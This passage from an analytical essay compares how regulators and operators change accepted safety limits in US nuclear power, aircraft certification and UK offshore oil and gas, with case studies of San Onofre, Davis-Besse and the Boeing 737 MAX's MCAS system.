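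Applicants would have to compare the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the frequency, not the best estimate, with these thresholds. That is a sensible precaution, but "data-backed" can mean little for rare events. By the rule of thumb used for the 787's battery cells, an event that has not happened in N reactor-years has an upper bound of about 3/N per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so an event that had never happened in any of them would have a bound of about 1 in 6,700. On that evidence alone, it would still be a design basis event. Showing by counting that its frequency is below one in a million would take about three million reactor-years without an occurrence. Engineers will have to rely on records of similar parts, physical models and expert judgement, especially for a design that nobody has yet operated.

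It also matters that the NRC counts how often initiating events occur, rather than whole accident sequences. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 2,000 reactor-years, and the pumps that should respond fail once in 1,000 attempts. The break is a design basis event, even though the break and the pump failure happen together only once in two million reactor-years. The NRC chose initiating events because estimating the frequency of sequences would usually take a full risk assessment, which its older licensing rules do not require. An applicant might try to get a lower frequency by including an unrelated equipment failure in its definition of the initiating event. The draft guidance restricts this, and the advisory committee asked the staff to explain the restrictions more clearly.

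#### Reservations among supporters

According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or between $0.8 billion and $1.26 billion after discounting future savings.

The advisory committee broadly supported the rule but had several reservations. It suggested adding criteria for the consequences of events, because the thresholds sort events only by frequency and would put two equally frequent events in the same category even if one would do far more harm. It also disagreed with a passage in the draft guidance that treats compliance with the older licensing rules as enough to ensure adequate defence in depth. Those rules reflect experience with large water-cooled reactors,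 and the committee did not think it evident that they would be enough for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history.

The definitions were also a problem, because the new terms differ from those in the Licensing Modernization Project, an existing method for advanced reactors that estimates the frequency of whole sequences of events and uses different cut-offs. The committee warned that the breadth of the changes and the speed of the drafting could produce contradictions, and asked the staff to look for them before making the rule final. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, made a similar request about overlaps with the NRC's other proposals. She also asked the agency to keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment. These critics broadly want the rule to succeed, and their concerns include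 gaps that an applicant could use as well as untidy drafting.

Under another provision, the NRC would still prefer sites where few people live, but would allow reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. It has not yet written the guidance for those assessments. Under such an assessment, a large enough benefit to society could justify a higher risk to people living nearby. Under its 1986 safety goals, the NRC instead compares that risk with the other dangers those people already face.

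The NRC had not finalised the proposal by late October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, completed on 22 October, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the presidential order. If the NRC adopts the accident definitions as proposed, they will apply to applications submitted 180 days or more after the rule takes effect. Existing operators could adopt them voluntarily, and some could then stop analysing accidents below the credibility threshold.

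## Changing a limit after it has been accepted

Some American reactors have been running since the early 1970s. In that time, operators have replaced worn equipment, adopted better calculation methods and looked for ways to produce more electricity, while regulators have learned about dangers that nobody considered in the original reviews. Both need to know when an operator may make a change on its own judgement and how much a regulator must prove before it can require one.

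### What a reactor operator may change without asking

Under section 50.59 of Title 10, an operator may alter the plant or the procedures described in its safety analysis report without the NRC's approval, provided the change leaves the technical specifications alone. It must apply for a licence amendment if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident analysed in the report would happen, or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction
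- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against the release of radioactivity
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses

The word "minimal" dates from 1999. Under the earlier rule, the test was whether the probability or consequences of an accident might increase at all. The NRC says it rewrote the rule because operators had applied the old criteria inconsistently. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC gives rough numbers for "minimal". An operator may generally accept a rise of up to 10 per cent in the frequency of an accident, or up to a doubling of the chance that equipment will malfunction. For radiation doses, it may use up to a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

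If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25, one change may use a tenth of the 20 rem gap, raising the dose to 7. The next may use a tenth of the remaining 18, so repeated changes approach the limit without reaching it. The guideline for accident frequency does not cap the cumulative increase. The operator compares each change with the plant as already modified, so eight successive rises of 10 per cent would more than double the original frequency. The operator must send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years, and NRC inspectors examine a sample of them.

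Technical specifications are different because they are part of the licence, so an operator always needs a licence amendment to change one, even to make a limit stricter. The Atomic Energy Act requires an amendment for significant changes to a plant, and the NRC has wide discretion to decide by rule which changes outside the specifications are significant. In an emergency, operators may depart from a specification if they need to do so immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate action that complies.

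Unlike an amendment, a change under 50.59 involves no public notice or chance to request a hearing, so when an operator decides that it does not need approval, outsiders cannot object beforehand. Challengers who do get a hearing will also have less material than before, because the new hearing rules remove the NRC staff's hearing file from the documents that the parties must disclose, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

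### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison operated two reactors at San Onofre, California. Each had two steam generators, which passed heat from the radioactive reactor water to ordinary water through thousands of thin tubes. The tubes help prevent a radioactive release, because a broken one lets reactor water into the steam system and possibly outside.

By the 2000s the original tubes were wearing out, and Edison ordered replacement generators from the Japanese company Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The replacements served the same purpose and fitted in the same space, but each had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than the original, and the tubes were made of a different alloy. The designers also removed a central support column to make room for more tubes. Edison applied for amendments to the few technical specifications affected and replaced the generators under 50.59, as other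 American operators had done with theirs. The new generators entered service in 2010 and 2011.

On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak after less than a year of operation. The operators shut the reactor down, and the radioactivity that escaped was far below the permitted level. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. Inspectors then found wear on more than 3,000 of the nearly 39,000 tubes in the two units, and eight tubes in Unit 3 failed pressure tests. Steam had moved so fast through part of the generators, and carried so little water to damp vibration, that neighbouring tubes struck each other. NRC inspectors found that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the flow speeds by a factor of three or four.

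Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that changes this large had needed an amendment from the start. Edison answered that it had tested the replacement against 50.59 and met every criterion. The inspectors questioned two of Edison's evaluations, in which it had changed a method of calculation without adequately considering whether the change counted as a departure. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general reported that agency inspectors who reviewed Edison's paperwork in 2009 had missed an opportunity to find its weaknesses.

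A Mitsubishi report that became public in early 2013 listed compliance with 50.59 among the constraints on the design. According to the report, the design team had considered changes that would have made the steam wetter but had not adopted them. Senator Barbara Boxer of California took this as evidence that the companies had rejected a safer design to avoid a review. Edison denied that it would have installed generators it knew to be unsafe. Even on Edison's account, a rule that exempts small changes from review gives a designer some reason to keep a change small when a bigger one would be better.

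Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at 70 per cent power for five months. In May 2013 a panel of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled that the NRC's process for deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment, which entitled opponents to a hearing. In June Edison announced that it would close both units permanently, blaming uncertainty over when it could restart. The NRC's commissioners later set the ruling aside because the closure had made it moot, so nobody ever settled whether the restart had required a licence amendment.

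A full review in 2009 might not have prevented the damage. Reviewers would have had to question the results of a flow model that Mitsubishi had used on earlier generators, and the calculated speeds looked acceptable. But Edison would have had to justify the new generators in advance, which would have given reviewers a reason to ask about the model.

### Material changes and five-yearly reviews offshore

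British offshore law also lets the operator judge first whether a change needs consent. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator must revise its safety case when appropriate, and any revision that makes a "material change" has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator must normally submit the marked-up safety case at least three months before the change, or six weeks before if the revision concerns two installations working together.

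The regulations do not define a material change, but they settle three cases. Moving a production platform to a new site or converting it to another use is always material. Drilling or working on a well never is, because the operator has to notify the regulator separately and may not begin if the regulator objects. Everything else requires judgement, and HSE has issued an information sheet on this, listed on its *Safety cases* page. The test is looser than the eight criteria in 50.59. Because it has no numbers, it is harder for an operator to exploit than a fixed percentage, but two operators may reach different answers about the same modification.

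British operators must also thoroughly review the whole safety case within five years of its first acceptance and at least every five years after that, and send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days. The regulator can order an extra review at any time. These reviews can catch changes that nobody decided to make, such as corrosion, the loss of experienced staff or the combined effect of small modifications that were each immaterial, but only if the operator, which does the reviewing, notices them.

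### When a new version of an aircraft must meet newer rules

An aircraft manufacturer needs some form of FAA approval for every change to a certified design. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, follow a simple procedure. For larger changes, the manufacturer and the FAA must decide which edition of the rules applies, an important choice when the original certificate is decades old.

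Section 21.101 of Title 14 generally requires a changed aircraft to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, for any part of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where the newer rule would not add materially to safety or would be impractical. The FAA automatically treats a change as significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

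If a manufacturer fits new engines to a 30-year-old design, the engines, their mountings and the parts of the wing that carry them would have to meet current rules, but the passenger doors could stay as they were. That saves the manufacturer the cost of redesigning a door with a good service record. Deciding where the effects of a change end is difficult, because heavier engines in a new position can alter how the whole aircraft handles.

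The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is legally an amendment of a design certified in 1967. The FAA accepted that meeting parts of the modern rule on how warnings reach the crew would be impractical for the aircraft. After two MAX aircraft crashed, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended in 2019 that the FAA examine such changes across the whole aircraft instead of item by item. Congress told the FAA in 2020 to revise its approach.

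The rule still does more to bring old designs up to date than American nuclear law, under which replacing a reactor's steam generators does not oblige a company to bring the systems around them up to current standards.

### What the NRC must prove to impose a change

When the NRC adds to or changes the requirements for something it has already approved, it calls the new requirement a backfit. Section 50.109 covers new regulations as well as new staff interpretations of old ones. The NRC may impose a backfit only if a documented analysis shows that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost.

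An invented example shows how demanding this can be. Suppose a filter would reduce the frequency of a large release from a reactor by 5 in a million a year. Suppose also that such a release would give the surrounding population a combined dose of 2 million person-rem (1 rem each for 2 million people, for instance). The filter would avoid an expected 10 person-rem a year, or 200 over the plant's remaining 20 years. At $5,200 for each person-rem avoided, the value in NRC guidance from 2022, the health benefit is worth $1.04 million before discounting. A fuller analysis would add the value of avoided evacuation and property damage, but those benefits would have to be very large for a $15 million filter to pass.

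The NRC's staff faced a similar problem after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2012 they recommended filtered vents for 31 American boiling-water reactors, at about $15 million each. They conceded that the calculated benefits alone did not cover the cost, and justified the recommendation partly by the value of an extra layer of protection. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters but required vents that would work in a severe accident.

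The NRC applies no cost test to a change that is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the basic standard in the Atomic Energy Act. It may consider cost only when choosing among ways to provide that protection. This exception took its present form after a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it let the NRC weigh cost when deciding what protection was adequate. The NRC used the exception in 2012 to order portable pumps, generators and other emergency measures after Fukushima. It may also skip the cost test to bring a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules.

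Exelon, then the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, successfully challenged a use of the compliance exception. In October 2015, NRC staff told the company that valves on the reactor cooling system might stick open after releasing water, which could turn a fairly common fault into a serious accident. The staff had accepted Exelon's analysis of this problem in 2001 and 2004, but now said the plants did not comply with the rules. Exelon appealed, and in September 2016 the head of the NRC's staff overturned their decision because they were applying a new position rather than correcting an earlier mistake. If the staff had raised the same doubt in 2001, they could have withheld approval until Exelon provided a better analysis.

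### Airworthiness directives and groundings

The FAA's main tool for changing an accepted design is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires airlines to inspect, repair or modify an aircraft, or to operate it differently. The FAA may issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type. It normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, but in an emergency it can make a directive effective as soon as the airlines receive it. Anyone who flies an aircraft that doesn't comply breaks federal law on every flight. An airline can propose another way of achieving the same level of safety.

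The FAA estimates what a directive will cost but does not have to show that the benefits are greater. It has reasoned that the original airworthiness rules already passed a cost-benefit test, and that a directive only restores the level of safety they were meant to provide. The NRC could argue much the same about some backfits, but its rule restricts that argument more.

The FAA can ground a fleet with a directive that forbids flight until airlines have made a repair, as it did for the 787 in January 2013, or with an emergency order, as it did for the 737 MAX. After the first MAX crash, in October 2018, it issued a directive on pilot procedures and allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on the flight-control software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if the software stayed as it was. After the second crash,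 on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and European authorities did so on 12 March. The FAA was still saying on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding the MAX, but it did so the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

The FAA had wanted evidence that the two accidents were linked before it grounded the aircraft, while other authorities grounded it on suspicion of a link. Requiring such evidence is reasonable for a repair that can wait, but delaying a grounding may lead to another crash.

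### Who has to prove what

British offshore regulators have less to show than the NRC before they can require a change. When they direct an operator to revise its safety case, they must give their reasons and allow at least 28 days, but the 2015 regulations do not require them to show that the benefits exceed the cost. If they then suspend the safety case, the installation must stop operating until they are satisfied that lifting the suspension will not endanger anyone. Inspectors can also prohibit an activity that they believe carries a risk of serious personal injury. A direction or suspension, like a refusal, stays in force during an appeal.

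| | Before acceptance | After acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors | The applicant must show that the plant will adequately protect the public | The NRC must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, unless an exception applies |
| Aircraft | The applicant must show that the design meets every applicable rule | The FAA must find an unsafe condition that is likely in other aircraft of the type |
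| UK offshore | The operator must make a case that satisfies the regulator | The regulator must explain why a revision is necessary, or conclude that the proposed safeguards fall short of the law |

In all three industries, a regulator can hold up a proposal over a doubt but needs firmer grounds to reopen a decision. There are good reasons for this. A company that has spent billions on a plant needs some assurance that a new reviewer with different opinions will not make it rebuild, and few companies would invest without it. A running plant also has an operating record, which is better evidence than a prediction. But years without an accident are weak evidence about rare failures, and the cost of a shutdown gives regulators a reason to hesitate that is unrelated to the plant's safety.

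### The inspection deadline at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the metal nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could force the nozzle out and leave a hole. That August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors how they had inspected their nozzles. It asked the most susceptible plants to inspect by 31 December or explain why they should be allowed more time.

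Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio run by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, was one of the most susceptible. Its operator wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the metal of the pressure boundary, so a leaking nozzle would have required a prompt shutdown, but nobody could confirm a leak without an inspection. NRC staff thought the plant probably had cracked or leaking nozzles and drafted an order that would have shut it down by the end of December.

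The operator lobbied against the order and presented risk calculations. In late November it offered to shut down on 16 February, about six weeks earlier than it had planned, and to take precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

Workers inspecting the nozzles after the February shutdown found cracks in several, some of which went right through the metal. In early March, while repairing one of the nozzles, they discovered that acid from the leaking reactor water had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the vessel head, where the steel was more than six inches thick. At the bottom of the cavity, only the stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's pressure. The lining was less than half an inch thick and was never meant to carry that load. The NRC later estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's condition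 over the preceding year, including other faults found during the shutdown, would have led to core damage, compared with its usual benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year.

The operator had missed or misread years of warnings. A photograph from the 2000 refuelling shutdown showed rust-coloured deposits running down the vessel head, and workers had left some of them in place, which hid the metal beneath. The operator had also given the NRC an inaccurate account of its earlier inspections. It later paid a $5.45 million civil penalty to the NRC and $28 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors.

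The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a desire to reduce the financial impact on the company had in large part driven the staff's decision. He also found that the agency seemed to have set an unreasonably high standard by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected his conclusions and said the staff had based their decision on safety. In 2004 Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk and that even its low estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

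Nobody knew about the cavity in November 2001, but the staff knew that the plant probably had leaks and that only an inspection could settle the matter. A company applying for its first licence in those circumstances would have had to inspect before starting the reactor. Because Davis-Besse was already running, it could keep operating despite the uncertainty.

### The NRC's proposals of 2026

The proposed rule of July 2026 would give operators more freedom under 50.59. For the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction, an operator could use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The operator would calculate the change in the frequency of core damage and of a large early release, and would have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins. The risk model would have to cover the proposed change and be one that the NRC found acceptable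 in an earlier application. The other criteria would stay the same, and operators could still use engineering judgement.

The second proposal would let an operator adopt a new method of analysis without an amendment if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for checking the method. At present an operator needs an amendment to replace a method described in its safety analysis report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. The programme would include verification (whether the software solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the results match reality) and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. The NRC would approve a programme for each method of evaluation, and the operator would then judge whether a new version passed.

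The agency argues that the current rule discourages operators from replacing old methods with more accurate ones, because they must pay for a review each time. It cites the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on judging how a company establishes the credibility of its models. It adds that risk assessments can reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses. Both proposals would also spare reviewers from examining changes that hardly matter. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hopes to put a final version before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

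The San Onofre case suggests some caution about both proposals. Edison could have run a risk assessment on its new generators and found no increase in the frequency of core damage, because an analyst would normally have assumed that new tubes fail no more often than others. The risk figure would have contained the same mistake as the design. The second proposal could have helped, since a serious validation programme might have caught the error by comparing the flow model with measurements, if the people running it had been willing to doubt their supplier's model.

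The NRC expects its approach to methods to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, whose designers often lack experimental data when they first apply for a licence. Operators could then improve their methods as data came in. But validating a model means comparing it with data, and these plants would have the least data in their early years. The case for the change is much stronger at plants with decades of measurements.

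Reviewing a programme instead of each model also requires experienced reviewers, and the NRC is losing them. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. A regulator with fewer staff has more reason to let operators approve minor changes, and is less able to notice when an operator has wrongly called a change minor.

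#### Changes to certified reactor designs

The 2025 presidential order also directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design during construction. In response, the proposal would remove one of the seven grounds on which the NRC can change a design that it has certified by rule for use at many sites. The ground to be removed allows changes that would make plants more alike.

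This is a small restriction, since few people would want the NRC to alter a half-built reactor just for uniformity. Another part of the proposal would make it easier to order a change at a single plant. The commissioners would no longer have to consider whether the special circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from making that plant different from the others.

Companies building certified designs would gain more. Southern Nuclear needed nearly 200 licence amendments while it built two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. It needed permission to change even some text with little or no bearing on safety, and one amendment was for editing a bibliography. The proposal would let operators depart from many of the main design descriptions without approval if the change passed tests like those in 50.59. It would also tighten the tests by extending them to all severe accidents. The current tests cover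 equipment for accidents in which molten fuel escapes from the reactor vessel, but not all equipment for other severe accidents, and the NRC acknowledges that an operator could in theory permanently remove some of that equipment without approval.

The July proposal would also let the NRC renew a reactor's operating licence for up to 40 years at a time instead of 20, and would drop the rule against applying more than 20 years before the old licence expires. The NRC argues that Congress chose the original 40-year term for financial and antitrust reasons, not safety, and that operators have been finding and dealing with ageing in good time. But renewal is one of the few scheduled occasions when an American operator has to satisfy the NRC again about an existing plant, though the safety review mainly concerns ageing. Over the same 40 years, a British offshore operator would have to review its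 safety case thoroughly at least eight times.

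## Who checks the operator's work: delegation, independent verifiers and the regulator's own experts

Every limit that an operator proposes depends on calculations and tests that someone has to check. In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of this checking on the government's behalf, an arrangement known as delegation. British offshore law requires the operator to hire an independent verifier for its critical equipment. The NRC relies more on its own staff and advisers, who test the operator's analysis directly.

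| | Delegation (FAA) | Independent verification (UK offshore) | Direct review (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The manufacturer, though the FAA must now approve new members | The operator | The NRC |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The operator | The NRC, which recovers most of its costs from industry in fees |
| What the checker decides | Whether the design meets a rule | Whether critical equipment is suitable and in good condition | Whether the analysis supports the limit |
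| What an objection does | Holds up the finding | Goes on record, and the operator has to respond | Can block approval |

Industry provides most of the money in all three arrangements. It matters more who picks the checkers and who controls their pay and careers.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to make findings for it. Since 2009 it has authorised large manufacturers to run units that make findings on its behalf, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Each company selects and pays the members of its unit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that these employees, known as authorised representatives, should uphold the interests of the FAA and the flying public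 in this work, not the company's commercial interests.

When a manufacturer has to show that a bracket can carry a certain load, a company engineer writes a stress report and a member of the company's FAA-authorized unit checks it. If the member finds that the bracket meets the rule, the FAA can accept the finding without repeating the work. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and can take any of them back. For a new airliner, it keeps decisions about the certification basis, special conditions and exemptions, as well as the final decision to issue the type certificate. It also approves the unit's procedures and audits its work. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

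### The verifier that a British operator hires

Until the 1990s, a British offshore platform needed a certificate of fitness from one of a few approved bodies, mostly the societies that also inspect and classify ships. The operator now has more to do. It lists the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one, such as gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. It normally writes a performance standard for each part and appoints an independent and competent person, usually a specialist company, as verifier.

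The verifier comments on the list and on the plan for examining the equipment, and the operator must record any reservation it has about either. The verifier then examines and tests the equipment, often offshore, and reports whether each item is suitable and in good repair. Unlike the regulator's specialists, who decide from documents, the verifier can test whether a valve closes in the time stated in the safety case.

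The law allows verifiers to come from inside the company, as long as they do not check their own earlier work and are independent enough of the responsible managers to be objective. The operator can replace a verifier whose reports it dislikes. The verifier reports to the operator and cannot stop production, so a serious reservation has little effect unless the operator acts on it or an inspector reads it.

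The scheme also concentrates on equipment. In the temporary refuge example, a verifier could test whether the building leaks more than 22 per cent of its air in an hour. It could question that standard but would not normally redo the estimates of fires and escape times that produced it. If the crew needed 90 minutes instead of 60, the refuge could pass every test and still be inadequate.

### The NRC's own calculations, inspectors and advisers

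NRC reviewers sometimes repeat an applicant's analysis with their own computer models, a check the agency calls a confirmatory calculation. They do this when the design is new, the margin is small or the result matters a great deal to safety. The staff build a model of the plant, simulate the same accident and compare their results with the applicant's.

Suppose an applicant calculates that the hottest fuel cladding would reach 1,950 degrees Fahrenheit after a pipe break, and the NRC staff's model gives 2,080. Both results are below the NRC's limit of 2,200, but the 130-degree difference is about half the margin the applicant claimed, so a reviewer would want to know what caused it. If the staff's model gave 2,250, the applicant would have to explain the discrepancy or change the design.

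The check is less independent when it uses the applicant's inputs. If both models use the applicant's figure for how easily water flows through the core, they can agree and both be wrong. The NRC found the faulty flow speeds at San Onofre through a comparison of this kind, but only after the tubes had failed.

The NRC also stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at each operating power plant. They watch tests and maintenance and can enter almost any part of the plant. The agency normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the operator's staff. Resident inspectors see how the operator behaves between applications, which reviewers can't see from documents. But at Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors knew of several symptoms of the leak, including air filters that kept clogging with rust, and did not follow them up.

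The part-time experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards check the work of both the applicant and the NRC's staff. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the committee advises the commissioners on reactor hazards and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. It also reviews each application for a construction permit or operating licence for certain facilities (NRC, 2024). The committee publishes its advice in letters, which the commissioners can disregard.

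The committee's review of the NuScale reactor shows what an extra reader can add. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the nuclear reaction. In some accidents, the water would boil and then condense, leaving the boron behind. In March 2020, three years into the NRC's review, the committee pointed out that this diluted water could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so that the water would mix better. The committee supported certification in July but wanted later applicants to address the remaining questions about dilution. A problem like this, which crosses several specialties, is easy to miss when each specialist reviews one chapter, though one case does not show how often the committee finds something that the staff would have missed.

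### A value that changed: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight computer. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor shows that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high.

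Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", for which FAA guidance allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds.

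Test flights then showed that the aircraft also pitched up too easily at low speed. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so engineers increased the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. They also removed the g-force condition, which left MCAS dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the pilots corrected the trim and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Two activations without a correction could move the stabiliser most of the way to its limit.

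Boeing concluded that the change did not make a failure more hazardous, so it did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The document that FAA engineers had seen still gave 0.6 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

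According to the House committee's timeline, two senior managers approved the redesign at 8:00 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official to ask permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official, who might have asked about the redesign, did not know about it and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign either, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

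In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim because, according to the meeting minutes, calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They checked the plan with an authorised representative, who agreed to it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, and that calling it an extension of Speed Trim was technically accurate.

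The employees acting for the FAA also came close to finding the problem. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Company engineers knew enough to ask the right question, which supports the argument for using them. But nobody at the FAA saw the exchange, and the answer did not lead to a test.

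Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents six times between 2015 and 2018 but did not tell the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. If the FAA had rated such an activation catastrophic, the design could not have passed, because FAA guidance does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

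On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the search for the victims. A replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

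Accident investigators did not blame Boeing alone. Indonesia's investigators cited the dependence on one sensor, the assumptions about pilots and the missing guidance on MCAS, along with a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, published in 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a part but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. Although better maintenance or flying might have prevented either crash, an aircraft's safety assessment has to allow for faulty sensors and slow responses, and the "major" rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly.

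The committee's Democratic staff produced the House report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An international panel convened by the FAA examined the MAX in 2019 and reached similar conclusions about the review, though in milder language. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel described how MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and asked whether poor communication kept anyone from considering the consequences. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, reported the panel's finding that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing's description also lacked full details of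 when MCAS would act and how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the system was flawed, since a compliant model had crashed twice in five months. The panel warned more narrowly that meeting every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe when complicated systems interact in ways the rule-writers did not foresee.

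Boeing's decision not to submit a revised assessment resembles an American reactor operator's decision that a change needs no licence amendment. In both cases, the company judges whether a change matters enough for the regulator to review. If it wrongly decides that the change doesn't, the regulator never does the review that might have caught the mistake.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. It must approve each new member of a company unit that does delegated work, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with members' work.

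The duty to disclose most directly addresses what happened with MCAS, because it depends less on the company's opinion of the hazard. The review of assumptions could also have revealed the ten-second test, if an FAA engineer had asked for Boeing's simulator data. Neither change helps much unless the FAA has staff who can recognise which assumptions to challenge.

The act also required an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with these units. The panel reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. It made 53 recommendations and found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel found that they could still retaliate against the unit's members, particularly through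 pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. That is a serious weakness three years after the act, because managers who control pay can put pressure on employees without threatening them.

The FAA has nevertheless kept the arrangement. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June. It has been more cautious about airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing these for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Since late September 2025 Boeing and the FAA have issued them in alternating weeks, which lets FAA inspectors compare the company's results with their own. This is a sensible way to test a delegate, but it concerns manufacturing, so good results would be weak evidence that Boeing's unit would catch a design change like the one to MCAS.

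### Whether company staff should do the checking

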